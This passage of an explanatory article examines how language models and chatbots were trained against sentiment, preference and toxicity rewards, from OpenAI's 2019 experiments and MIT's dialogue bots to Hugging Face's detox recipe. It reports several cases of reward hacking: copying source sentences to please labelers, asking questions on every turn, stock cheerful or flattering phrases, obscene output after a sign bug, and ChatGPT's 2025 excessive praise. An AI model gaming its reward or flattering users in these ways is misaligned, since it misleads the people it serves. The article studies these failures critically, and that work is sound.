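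The researchers had reason to worry, because the labelers often disagreed with them and with one another. The main text of the paper gives the 38% quoted earlier as the rate of agreement between researchers and labelers on sentiment, but this appears to be a mistake. A table in the appendix gives 38% as the rate at which two labelers chose the same continuation out of four. A researcher and a labeler agreed 44% of the time, and two researchers 62%, each give or take five points. Random picks would agree 25% of the time.

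These low agreement rates weaken the 77% result less than they may seem to. The researchers measured agreement on four continuations from the same untrained model, which are often about equally cheerful, whereas two differently trained models are easier to tell apart. Random mistakes by the labelers would also pull the result towards 50%, so the true preference would be stronger than 77%. A bias that the labelers share is therefore a greater concern than random mistakes.

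There was such a bias in the same study's summarisation task. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the labelers seem to have checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. OpenAI disagreed with the labelers in its announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

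This problem is probably smaller for sentiment than for summarization. The goal was text that people find positive and happy, so the labelers' opinion is close to being the goal itself, whereas a summary can be inaccurate even if labelers like it. OpenAI could have settled the question with little extra work by using a second group of judges who had supplied no training data.

### The sign-flip bug

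The KL penalty kept the continuations fluent, and an accident during the project showed that it does so even when the reward is badly wrong. While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favoured what the labelers liked least. Normally such a bug gives itself away. If it flips the sign of the whole penalised reward, r − β log(π/ρ), training maximises −r + β log(π/ρ). The policy would then earn a bonus for moving away from the reference model and would soon write gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues describe the error only briefly, but the natural reading is that the two flips combined like this:

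R = −(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The penalty is back to normal and only the preference is reversed. By the same reasoning as before, the best policy is proportional to ρ e^(−r/β), so it produces fluent text that the labelers would hate. In *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script, Jai and Writer guess that somebody deleted a minus sign. OpenAI has not published the faulty code.

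The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so these counted as the worst text. The policy quickly learned to write nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line. A labeler who saw repeated obscene continuations could then have halted the training.

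The reward came from human labelers, so the accident isn't evidence about review classifiers in particular. It does show that the KL penalty and the reward have separate effects. The penalty keeps the text readable whatever the reward favours, so a developer who checks samples only for fluency would miss a reward with the wrong sign. Once the sign had changed, a rule meant to keep offensive text out made such text a clear target for the policy.

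### The model that always wrote about weddings

A better-known story about OpenAI's sentiment rewards is that one model turned every text into a wedding party. The story is an anecdote, and OpenAI has published no data on it. The written source is *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by a pseudonymous researcher called Janus, who did the work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Janus heard the story from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 study, and introduces it with the words "something like this".

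According to the post, Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a positive-sentiment reward model. Whatever the prompt, the model's text eventually turned to a wedding party. The transition usually made sense in the story, but in at least one case the model ended its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party. The team had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further.

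In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano writes that OpenAI's first project on fine-tuning language models from human feedback finished in 2019 and that he left the company at the start of 2021, so the wedding model must date from before he left. The fiction prompts and the positive-sentiment reward match the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, and the model may well have come out of the same work, but the post doesn't state this. It also doesn't state whether the reward came from the review classifier or from a preference model trained on human choices.

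The behaviour is plausible even without data. If the reward model was a weak judge of sentiment, it may have been more confident that weddings are happy than that anything else is, which would have made a wedding the best ending for every story. The formula for the optimal policy shows how suddenly such an ending can become common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reference model ends one story in 100,000 with a wedding party, and that the reward model scores those endings 3 points above all others. At β = 1, the optimal policy would write a wedding about once in 5,000 stories, and a developer would probably never notice. At β = 0.25 it would do so in 62% of stories, and at β = 0.2 in 97%. A penalty that is slightly too weak can therefore turn a rare ending into almost the only one, which fits the description of the behaviour as an accident.

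Janus uses the anecdote as an example of mode collapse, where a model becomes strongly biased towards particular outputs. Most of the post is about text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered to customers. It gave nearly identical answers to a question such as "are bugs real?" even when Janus altered the beginning of the answer. Its stock answers varied with the kind of question, whereas the model trained on sentiment seems to have steered every prompt to a wedding party. A likely reason is that a model trained to follow instructions is rewarded for responding to the request, so the best answer changes with the prompt, while a reward for sentiment alone can make the same ending best for every prompt.

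The section break interested Janus most. Once the model ended the story, the earlier text no longer constrained what could come next. Janus suggests that this might be power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving towards states with more options. Janus also predicts that the model would use section breaks more often when the story had no short, believable route to a wedding, and that further training would increase their use.

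The optimal-policy formula gives the same predictions without invoking power-seeking. If two continuations have equal reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model. In a story about an engaged couple, a smooth transition to a wedding is much more likely than a scene break, so the policy would use the smooth transition. In the middle of a sea battle, a smooth transition is very unlikely, but novelists often start new scenes, so the policy would use a scene break. As β falls, weddings reached in either way displace other endings. Nobody has published a test of these predictions on the wedding model, so it is not clear that they hold.

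The wedding model may not be typical of RLHF. Janus later added a correction to the post, saying that text-davinci-002 was probably not trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply to the post, found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in a model trained with RLHF. In some cases, the RLHF model's outputs were more varied than those of a model without such training. Strong optimisation against a flawed reward explains the weddings better than RLHF itself does.

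Published samples support that explanation. The policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus collapsed in the same way, giving unrelated passages the same continuation, though it was gibberish rather than a party. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also reproduces samples from a later OpenAI study, in which researchers deliberately over-optimised a model against a preference model for summaries. The over-optimised model wrote nearly every summary to a single template and repeated the same misspellings, such as "postponees". The reward in that study was based on human judgements of summaries, not on sentiment.

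## MIT's chatbots rewarded for cheerful and non-toxic conversation

OpenAI's 2019 models only added a sentence or two to a story. That same year, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and their collaborators trained chatbots on similar rewards and then let people chat with them. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) mainly rewarded signs that the user was enjoying the conversation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), finished later in 2019, scored what the bot itself wrote.

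The bots were small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word and keeps a running summary. They had roughly 77 to 95 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the GPT-2 model in OpenAI's main experiment, and used only the last five messages as context. People rated the quality of the untuned versions at only about 3 out of 7. The results therefore show how these rewards affect weak chatbots. A modern chatbot would have more good answers for a reward to reinforce.

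### Rewarding the user's enjoyment

Jaques and colleagues wanted to learn from what people say in a conversation, because few users press a rating button. They collected 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's answer, and computed most of the rewards from what the user wrote next. For sentiment they used DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets to predict how likely each of 64 common emojis is to go with a text. They weighted each emoji's probability by how positive the emoji was, and the sum was the sentiment score. They measured laughter by counting strings such as "ha" and "lol", and also rewarded long replies and long conversations. A few rewards were for the bot's own behaviour, such as asking questions.

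In this training, the bots learned only from stored conversations, so that the researchers could check them before letting the public use them. (Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot in 2016 within 24 hours of its release, after it picked up offensive language from users.) The method was a form of Q-learning, in which a network estimates, for every possible next word, how much reward the rest of the conversation will bring. The vocabulary had 20,000 words, and a few thousand conversations cover very few of the possible sentences, so many estimates are little better than guesses. Some are far too high, and a bot that picks the word with the highest estimate will pick those. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the bot would say the word, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but a bot learning from a fixed log can't test its estimates this way.

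Jaques and colleagues dealt with this by what they called KL control, which is the KL penalty in another form. For each word the bot received

r/c + log p − log π

where r is the reward, p is the word's probability under the original language model, π is its probability under the policy, and c does the job of β. They also made the estimates deliberately pessimistic, by computing each one several times with random parts of the network switched off and keeping the lowest value.

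Without KL control, the bot asked a question on every turn and made each message as long as the system allowed. The questions came from the question reward. In the version the group described in 2020, a message earned half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark, so "where did you get??" earned the full reward. With KL control, the sentences stayed realistic and the tone became polite and cheerful, as in "i'm so happy that you're not alone". That sentence joins two stock phrases and seems to suit few, if any, situations.

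The researchers noticed this change in tone after training and measured it by counting phrases. Their supportive list includes "you're not alone", "you'll be okay" and "it will get better", and their cheerful list includes "excited", "glad" and "the best". All of these would fit many different conversations. The bots trained to make users laugh were especially supportive and cheerful, which suggests that people type "haha" more often to be friendly than because something is funny.

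A sample conversation in the follow-up study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), shows how stock phrases can earn a reward based on users' replies. Asked "what's up?", the bot wished the user a great day, and the user thanked it and said this was very sweet. A sentiment classifier would give that reply a high score, though the bot had ignored the question and the user was probably just being polite.

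### What the raters thought

Ninety paid raters chatted with the 2019 bots and gave 718 ratings. They scored each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (whether answers had to do with what the user said) and empathy, so totals run from 5 to 35. Among the bots trained on a single reward, the one rewarded for the user's sentiment had the highest total, 15.40. The bot trained to ask questions had 14.71, the one trained to prolong the conversation 13.57, and the one trained on users' button presses 13.00.

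This supports using user sentiment as a reward. It worked better than users' explicit votes, probably because people voted too rarely to provide much training data. But the user-sentiment bot's lead over the question bot, 0.7 points, is smaller than the 95% margin of error on either score, which is about 1.5 points. In the 2020 study, which had 45,179 exchanges and 80 new raters, the user-sentiment bot narrowly had the highest quality score but ranked fourth of eight on total score.

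Jaques and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to the 2019 paper that their trained bots' quality ratings did not beat the untuned model's. They left out the untuned model's score, but reported it in the follow-up as 18.59. That is about 3.2 points above the best single-reward bot, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. The largest part of the gap, a little under half, came from diversity, where the untuned model scored 4.66 and the user-sentiment bot 3.23. The researchers suspected that the trained bots were keeping to the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards in the log, and they found that these bots did repeat themselves more.

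In both papers, the bot trained with KL control drew more positive replies from users than the untuned model did, as intended, but people liked talking to the untuned model better. The researchers wrote in 2020 that it was still an open question what to optimise to raise the overall ratings.

### Scoring the bot's own words

Saleh and colleagues started with a bot trained on 109,000 casual Reddit conversations and had it talk to a frozen copy of itself instead of a human, for three turns each, while a program scored its messages. DeepMoji again scored sentiment, this time in the bot's messages. Toxicity was scored by a simple word-based classifier trained on 160,000 comments from one of Jigsaw's public competitions, which people had labelled for insults, threats, obscenity and identity hate. The toxicity reward was the negative of the classifier's probability that a message was toxic. Other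 rewards favoured questions and messages similar in meaning to the other speaker's, and penalised repetition.

The MIT researchers compared two ways of training on these scores. One was REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes each word of a well-rewarded message more likely. The other was their own method, variational hierarchical reinforcement learning (VHRL). Their recurrent model first draws a list of numbers that represents the whole message, then writes the words. VHRL adjusts the choice of those numbers as well as the words. Neither method's published training objective includes a KL penalty.

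The toxicity reward made the chatbot less toxic. The researchers gave each model 10,000 messages from a test set and counted swear words in the replies. The untuned bot swore in 1.5% of its replies, and the trained bot swore less than a third as often. This count is independent of the reward model, but it is a narrow measure because swear words are the first thing a word-based classifier will learn.

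The sample conversations are less encouraging. When a user called the toxicity bot "so stupid", it replied "you're cute". This deflects the insult, but the other samples suggest that this was luck. When a user said "i hate you", it answered "but i don't know why". In a second conversation, a user called it an idiot, and it said that it was in its sunroom a lot, which was "a big deal to me". When the user called this stupid, it replied "i'm sorry you had to go through that".

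The sentiment bot also claimed to have a sunroom, and brought it up when a user said "hello!" to it. It called the room "a great feeling!" in one conversation and "a great time!" in another. When a user said they liked reading and cycling around Boston, it answered "i'm so excited for you!" and then "you're a good person". The researchers chose these samples to illustrate what each reward does, so the samples do not show how common such replies were.

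### The ratings of the sentiment and toxicity bots

One hundred paid workers rated the bots in this second study on quality, fluency, diversity and how much the replies depended on what the user had said. The four ratings add up to a total between 4 and 28, so the totals are not comparable with those of Jaques and colleagues. In the published totals, bots trained with only the sentiment reward scored 12.43 (REINFORCE) and 12.28 (VHRL), and bots trained with only the toxicity reward scored 11.98 (REINFORCE) and 12.82 (VHRL). The untuned bot scored 14.27.

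The printed totals suggest that rewarding nice words made the bots worse by one and a half to two points, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, the untuned bot's total comes from a separate rating study, and different groups of raters can be more or less generous. Second, the four ratings printed for each single-reward bot add up to 1.2 to 1.6 points more than its printed total. The sums are 13.7 and 13.8 for the sentiment bots and 13.4 and 14.3 for the toxicity bots, close to the untuned bot's 14.27. The totals in the other rating study do match their parts. The paper does not explain the mismatch. If the individual ratings are correct, the two rewards neither helped nor hurt the conversation much.

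This does not affect the ranking within the single-reward study. VHRL with the question reward ranked first, and REINFORCE with the same reward ranked last because its bot learned to ask one question over and over. The result depended on which shortcut the training algorithm could find.

### Combining five rewards

Saleh and colleagues concluded that single rewards were too easy to exploit. They put all five together in the hope that a trick that raised one score would lower another. A bot that repeats its question, for instance, now pays for the repetition. After rescaling the scores so that each had the same average and spread, they trained on this sum:

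0.15 × sentiment + 0.25 × question + 0.5 × repetition + 0.05 × similarity + 0.05 × toxicity

Half of the combined reward's weight is on the bot not repeating itself, and a twentieth is on toxicity, the reward the researchers were proudest of introducing. The table shows how raters scored bots trained on this reward by different methods. The researchers used chat length to measure how long people chose to keep talking.

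| Bot | Total (4 to 28) | Quality (1 to 7) | Diversity (1 to 7) | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 14.27 | 2.84 | 4.43 | 10.94 |
| Earlier offline method of Jaques and colleagues | 11.17 | 2.17 | 3.13 | 11.44 |
| VHRL, with the two levels trained separately | 12.24 | 2.46 | 3.61 | 12.14 |
| REINFORCE | 13.84 | 2.89 | 3.67 | 11.60 |
| VHRL | 14.49 | 2.91 | 4.26 | 12.84 |

Only full VHRL scored above the untuned bot, by 0.22 points. The table has no margins of error, but in the studies by Jaques and colleagues, with 40 or 45 ratings per bot, they were usually between 1.5 and 2 points. The safest reading is that VHRL made the bot more positive and less toxic without visibly harming the conversation. That is a respectable result for a developer who needs clean language, but weak evidence for the researchers' claim that the rewards made the conversation better.

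Jaques and colleagues' results give less support to combining rewards. With the same offline algorithm, their combined-reward bot scored 14.67 in the first rating study, against 15.40 for the bot rewarded for user sentiment alone. In the second study, the scores were 11.30 and 14.40.

Another weakness of the sum is that four of its five rewards do not depend on what the user said. The fifth, similarity, has a weight of only 0.05, and a bot can satisfy it by echoing the user's topic. "i'm so excited for you!" is positive, polite and, the first time, not a repetition. Combining rewards can discourage a trick that raises one reward but lowers another, but none of these rewards penalizes empty enthusiasm.

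The group had good reason to expect more from the combination. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) had let bots talk to themselves and scored the conversations for sentiment, coherence and similar features. Across bots, the combined score had a correlation above 0.7 with human ratings. But nobody had trained those bots to maximise the score, and by Goodhart's law the correlation may not hold once somebody does.

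### Happy users and happy words

A reward based on the user's reply, unlike one based only on the bot's own words, depends indirectly on the user's situation. Someone whose flight has been cancelled is unlikely to reply warmly to being called an amazing traveller, so empty praise should receive a lower reward.

*HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a small study from Hong Kong, tested this directly by training one bot on the sentiment of its own reply and another on a prediction of the user's next sentiment. Raters scored replies from 1 to 5 in 50 dialogues. The untuned bot scored 3.17 for relevance and 3.01 for empathy, the bot rewarded for its own sentiment scored 3.19 and 3.18, and the bot rewarded for the user's predicted sentiment scored 3.59 and 3.33. In one dialogue, the user says that they froze when their turn came to board a roller coaster. The bot trained on its own sentiment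 replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" and the bot trained on the user's replied "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." The untuned bot also said it sounded fun, so the first reward did not cause the mistake, but did not discourage it either. The predictor was right about the user's next sentiment only 71% of the time, and the raters read single replies instead of holding a conversation.

The 2020 study by Jaques and colleagues used live conversations and included both kinds of reward. The last column of the table is a standardised measure of positive signals, such as sentiment and laughter, in users' messages to each bot.

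| Bot | Total (5 to 35) | Quality (1 to 7) | Diversity (1 to 7) | Users' positive signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 16.03 | 2.65 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Rewarded for not repeating itself | 15.48 | 2.48 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| Rewarded for user's sentiment | 14.40 | 2.60 | 2.90 | 0.05 |
| Rewarded for its own sentiment | 12.05 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 0.14 |

People rated the bot rewarded for its own cheerful words lowest of the eight single-reward bots, and well below the untuned one. They also wrote the most positive replies to it. At least in a short chat with a stranger, people answer cheerful remarks cheerfully and can still rate the conversation poorly. This makes the user's tone a less independent check than it seems. If a bot can make users sound happier by being cheerful, training it on their happiness will partly reward its own cheerful words.

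Optimizing for user sentiment worked better in a later experiment with more data and a larger model. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages from people who had talked to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, to train classifiers that predict the user's reaction. A 3-billion-parameter version of the bot wrote 20 possible replies to each message, and the researchers picked the one with the best prediction. Raters preferred replies chosen to get a joyful answer of at least five words over the ordinary bot's by a margin of 9.5 percentage points, and the share of controversial replies fell from 17% to 8.5%. Replies chosen to get any answer at all lost to the ordinary bot's by one point and were controversial 24.5% of the time, perhaps because people tend to answer provocative messages.

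Picking the best of 20 replies is gentle optimisation, because no reply can become more than 20 times as common and the policy therefore stays within log 20, or about 3 nats, of the original. That may be why optimising for user sentiment helped here and not at MIT, though the larger model and the 200 times larger log are at least as likely to be the reason. Even so, another model classified 22.5% of the replies chosen for joy as insincere, compared with 20% of the ordinary bot's. Pang and colleagues also warn that a bot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or somebody's bad day.

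Users can also be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect, or annoyed by a correct one, as Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Lines*. They analysed how 372 Google developers wrote to a coding assistant. Only about 8% of messages carried any sentiment, nearly all of it negative, since people who get what they need tend to move on without comment. A developer's average sentiment had a correlation of just 0.15 with whether they came back to the tool. In April 2025, when ChatGPT was praising users excessively, OpenAI was using its thumbs-up ratings, a more explicit form of user approval.

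Jaques and colleagues also rewarded conversation length, which is an even more ambiguous signal. In the Google data, conversations with negative sentiment were the longest, at about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. *WildReward* (2026), however, counts a relevant follow-up question as positive feedback when it trains preference models on chat logs. Both readings are plausible, since people ask again when an answer interests them and when it has failed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on such reactions helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

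Current work on empathetic chatbots often replaces the live user with a simulated one. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tencent, used a large language model to play a person with a background, a goal and a hidden intention. The simulated person reported an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply, and the final score was the reward. A chatbot model with 7 billion parameters went from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark built on the same kind of simulated user. The best result came when the model had to write out its reasoning before each reply. Models trained without that step scored lower, 61.7 with the same algorithm, and tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". "You're not alone" was also on the MIT group's 2019 list of supportive phrases, although the Tencent model was about 90 times larger than MIT's and its reward depended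 on the whole conversation.

*Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe reward hacking when an ordinary preference model supplied the reward for empathetic dialogue. Comparing each reply with a reference answer and giving only a pass or a fail made training more robust. *EIBench* (2026) scores how upset a simulated user is separately from how much that user trusts the chatbot, on the grounds that relieving a feeling is different from improving a relationship. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the right reward changes within a conversation, because a person may need reassurance at first, then understanding, and practical advice by the end, whereas neither of MIT's sentiment rewards gave a chatbot an incentive to move beyond reassurance.

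## Fine-tuning against a hate-speech classifier

The MIT bots had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hugging Face later applied a similar reward to models with up to 6 billion and published the method as *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, in the documentation for TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), its free library for this kind of training. The method became a standard recipe, and *RL-IF* and *Dr. Post-Training*, the two 2026 studies of toxicity training mentioned earlier, still use the same kind of reward.

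### The TRL recipe

Training can't reduce toxicity in a model that never writes toxic text, so Hugging Face chose prompts likely to elicit it. It kept only the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a toxicity score above 0.3 and used openings of 10 to 15 tokens. Training went equally well with shorter and longer openings, but models trained on longer ones tended to write more toxic text.

The policy continues each prompt, and a hate-speech classifier scores the continuation. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a language model that developers use for analysing text rather than writing it. It gives every text two logits, z₀ for "not hate" and z₁ for "hate", and the probability that the text is harmless depends on the difference between them:

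p(not hate) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₀ − z₁)))

Hugging Face used z₀ alone as the reward. It also tried the probability and the logarithm of the toxicity score, but training went more smoothly with the raw logit. Like the log-odds of a sentiment classifier, z₀ has no upper limit.

The classifier's training constrains only the difference between the logits, so a text could have a higher z₀ without being any less likely to be hateful. This probably matters little, because one logit usually rises about as much as the other falls. Using the wrong logit would matter more. The recipe uses the first output, and a developer who used the second by mistake would train the model to write hate speech, much as OpenAI's sign error produced obscene stories.

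For the test, Hugging Face gave the models toxic comments from a different collection, had them write 30 more tokens, and averaged the toxicity scores of 400 examples.

| Model | Parameters | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.163 | 0.115 | −29% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.188 | 0.092 | −51% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.170 | 0.151 | −11% |

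The scores varied widely between texts, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. With 400 examples, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.02, which is as large as the 6-billion-parameter model's improvement. Hugging Face acknowledges that the gap is less clear for this model. It had frozen some layers to fit the training onto one graphics card, and suggests training more of them and using larger batches. It also found the largest models hard to train, because they could collapse if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was too high.

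Hugging Face measured toxicity with its own evaluation tool, which by default runs the same RoBERTa classifier that supplied the reward. The fall in the middle row is too large to be chance, but it mainly shows that the policy learned to score well on that classifier. The recipe includes no measurement of fluency, diversity or usefulness, and no human ratings. Hugging Face warns that toxicity classifiers are known to be biased and that reducing toxicity can make outputs less varied, and recommends checking fairness and diversity before using the models.

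### The classifier's training data

The classifier's training examples came from people trying to fool earlier versions of it. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) describes how trained annotators wrote and labelled about 40,000 entries in four rounds. About 15,000 are challenging variations on other entries, and 54% of the total are hateful. Models trained on the later rounds were harder to fool. The classifier in the TRL recipe comes from the fourth round, according to its model card, *LFTW R4 Target*.

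Training data of this kind should make the classifier harder to exploit than the word-based one at MIT, where avoiding swear words was probably most of the task. But hate speech is narrower than toxicity, because it attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. "You are an idiot" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but attacks no group, so a perfect hate-speech classifier would label it "not hate", along with recipes, weather reports and gibberish. The annotators labelled entries for hate, not for usefulness. The reward therefore does not measure most of what a developer wants from a chatbot, or even detect ordinary rudeness.

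### The course's example of exaggerated praise

Many newcomers have encountered this classifier in *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, an online course run by the education company DeepLearning.AI with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The course includes a lecture on reward hacking followed by a practical exercise, and students have published notes on both.

*Week 3 Part 1*, a student's close record of the lecture, describes a developer detoxifying a model. Given the prompt "this product is", the model adds "complete garbage", and the reward model rates the result as highly toxic. As training continues, the model learns to include phrases like "most awesome, most incredible" because they get very low toxicity scores. According to the lecture, the model could also start writing ungrammatical nonsense that happens to score well. Huang (2023) noted a second example from the same lecture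 in *Generative AI with LLMs Week 3 (1)*, "Beautiful love and world peace all around." The course uses a KL penalty to prevent this.

This is a teaching example, and neither set of notes mentions an experiment behind it. It also fits a sentiment reward better than a hate-speech reward. A sentiment classifier would penalise "complete garbage" and reward "most awesome". But calling a product garbage attacks no group, so the hate-speech classifier in the exercise would probably not flag it, and the policy would gain little from superlatives. The lecture blurs this distinction by describing its reward model as doing "sentiment analysis" while sorting texts into toxic and non-toxic.

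### The classroom exercise

In the exercise, students start with FLAN-T5, a Google model that has already learned to summarise everyday conversations. The exercise's title describes the goal as "more-positive summaries", while Fernando (2023), in *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries*, gives the aim as less toxic content. The students train the model further with PPO, but the reward is the RoBERTa classifier's "not hate" logit, which measures neither positivity nor toxicity.

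Some students posted odd results on the course's forum. These posts are anecdotes, and people with surprising results are more likely to post. In *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3*, slopez quoted the pair of summaries whose reward rose most, by about 0.6. Before training, the model wrote that Alice couldn't see her mother "because she's ill". Afterwards, it wrote that Alice couldn't see Mrs. Brown because her mother was ill "and she doesn't want to visit her.!" Neither summary is hateful. Average toxicity had fallen by 10%, but the student suspected that the model had only learned to exploit the classifier.

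The pair is weak evidence for that suspicion. The untrained model's summary was also garbled, and the model samples its words at random, so two summaries would differ even without training. Choosing the pair with the largest difference makes a chance difference look like an effect of training.

Other students found that their models had become more toxic. In *Toxicity mean value increased after detoxification*, the average toxicity score rose from 0.038 to 0.043 for one student and from 0.031 to 0.036 for another, but fell from 0.035 to 0.030 for a third. *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic* reports a rise from 0.027 to 0.044. *Lab 3 - decrease in toxicity score and performance after detoxification* reports a score 56% worse, along with worse summaries. The exercise worked as intended for a student in *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*, whose score fell from 0.042 to 0.018.

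Most of this is probably noise. The students should all have started from the same summariser, yet the scores before training range from 0.027 to 0.042. A progress bar in one post shows that the measurement covered 11 items, apparently one summary each. With so few summaries and the spread the students report, the rise from 0.027 to 0.044 and the fall from 0.042 to 0.018 could both be due to chance. The training was also very short, with about ten updates of 16 conversations each.

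A reply in *Lab 3 Qualitative Evaluation of PPO model; wonky results* pointed out that the conversations were not toxic to begin with, a problem that longer training would not have fixed. Average scores were about 0.03, roughly a fifth of what Hugging Face's models scored on toxic prompts. Hugging Face kept only prompts that scored above 0.3, and the exercise has no similar filter. When no summary is hateful, the reward varies only with features unrelated to hate, such as a name, a subject or a stray exclamation mark. PPO reinforces whatever scores above expectation, so it reinforces whichever of these features raise the score.

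Using the raw logit as the reward makes this worse. Suppose two summaries are equally likely before fine-tuning and have "not hate" logits of 2.9 and 3.5, a gap as large as the one slopez reported, and "hate" logits of −2.9 and −3.5. Their probabilities of being hateful are 0.3% and 0.1%, a difference too small to matter to readers. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy would write the second summary e^(0.6/0.2), or about 20, times as often as the first. If the reward were the probability of "not hate", it would write the second only 1.01 times as often.

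The exercise also has the classifier score each conversation together with its summary. A summary of an argument between neighbours may therefore get a lower reward than a summary of a birthday party, regardless of how well the model wrote either. PPO's value function can learn to predict this, since the conversation is also part of its input, but it has little chance to do so in ten updates.

### Research on GPT-2

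Earlier studies of toxicity rewards, from 2022 and 2023, were more careful than the recipe and have better measurements, but they mostly used versions of GPT-2, which are now several generations old.

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, wanted a reward that wouldn't punish a model for mentioning minorities, because toxicity classifiers often give false alarms when a text names a frequently attacked group. They trained their own classifier on 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw published in 2019, teaching it both to judge toxicity and to recognise which gender, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation a comment mentioned. Adding the second task raised the classifier's F1 score for toxicity, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.77 to 0.89.

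They then trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO and measured the results with Perspective instead of their own classifier. The share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 20 fell from 70% to 4%, and the share of non-toxic prompts fell from 23% to 0.5%. This is better evidence than Hugging Face's because the reward and the measurement came from different classifiers, although Jigsaw's labels influenced both classifiers.

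Besides toxicity, Faal and colleagues measured perplexity on prompts about particular groups of people. It stayed within about 10% of the original model's, except on prompts about religion, where it rose from 71 to 95. They also write that diversity was comparable, but their table contains only perplexity, and nobody rated the texts.

The researchers published samples for only five prompts. Given "After talking with her, I am sure she is full", the original GPT-2 continued with emotional turmoil and then sex. The trained model continued "of enthusiasm and constructive interest" and then discussed growing a company. Given "I am 99 percent sure it was someone being", the trained model wrote about an adviser responsible for a team's budget. The trained model's continuations are harmless and as bland as a company newsletter, as a toxicity reward should make them. When the researchers removed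 the KL penalty, the model repeated fragments such as "prec prec prec".

The penalty was not especially strict. Its target was 18 nats for a continuation of up to 20 tokens, which makes each token on average about two and a half times as likely as under the reference model, compared with about one and a half times in OpenAI's fiction experiment.

Perplexity can reveal gibberish, but it would not have exposed this sort of drift toward emptier responses, because language models assign high probability to stock phrases.

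*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) also asked people to evaluate the generated text. Its method, which does not use PPO, has the model write continuations, scores them with Perspective, and sorts them by score into five equal groups. It marks each group with its own special token, then trains the model to predict the text in every group from its token, with a KL penalty. After training, giving the model the best group's token makes it write more text of that kind. The table shows results for a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each. Diversity is the number of different two-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

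| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.5 | 0.80 |

Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity scores, so the human ratings matter more. Comparing pairs of texts, people found Quark's less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. In most pairs, they found neither less toxic. This difference is much smaller than the fall in the probability of toxicity from 52% to 3.5%, mainly because that measure depends on the most toxic of 25 attempts. People also rated Quark's texts more fluent (26% to 19%) and more relevant and logical (22% to 14%). Lu and colleagues write that people found Quark's text less toxic than every alternative, but Quark and PPO tied on toxicity at 12% each. Quark did lead PPO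 on fluency and relevance.

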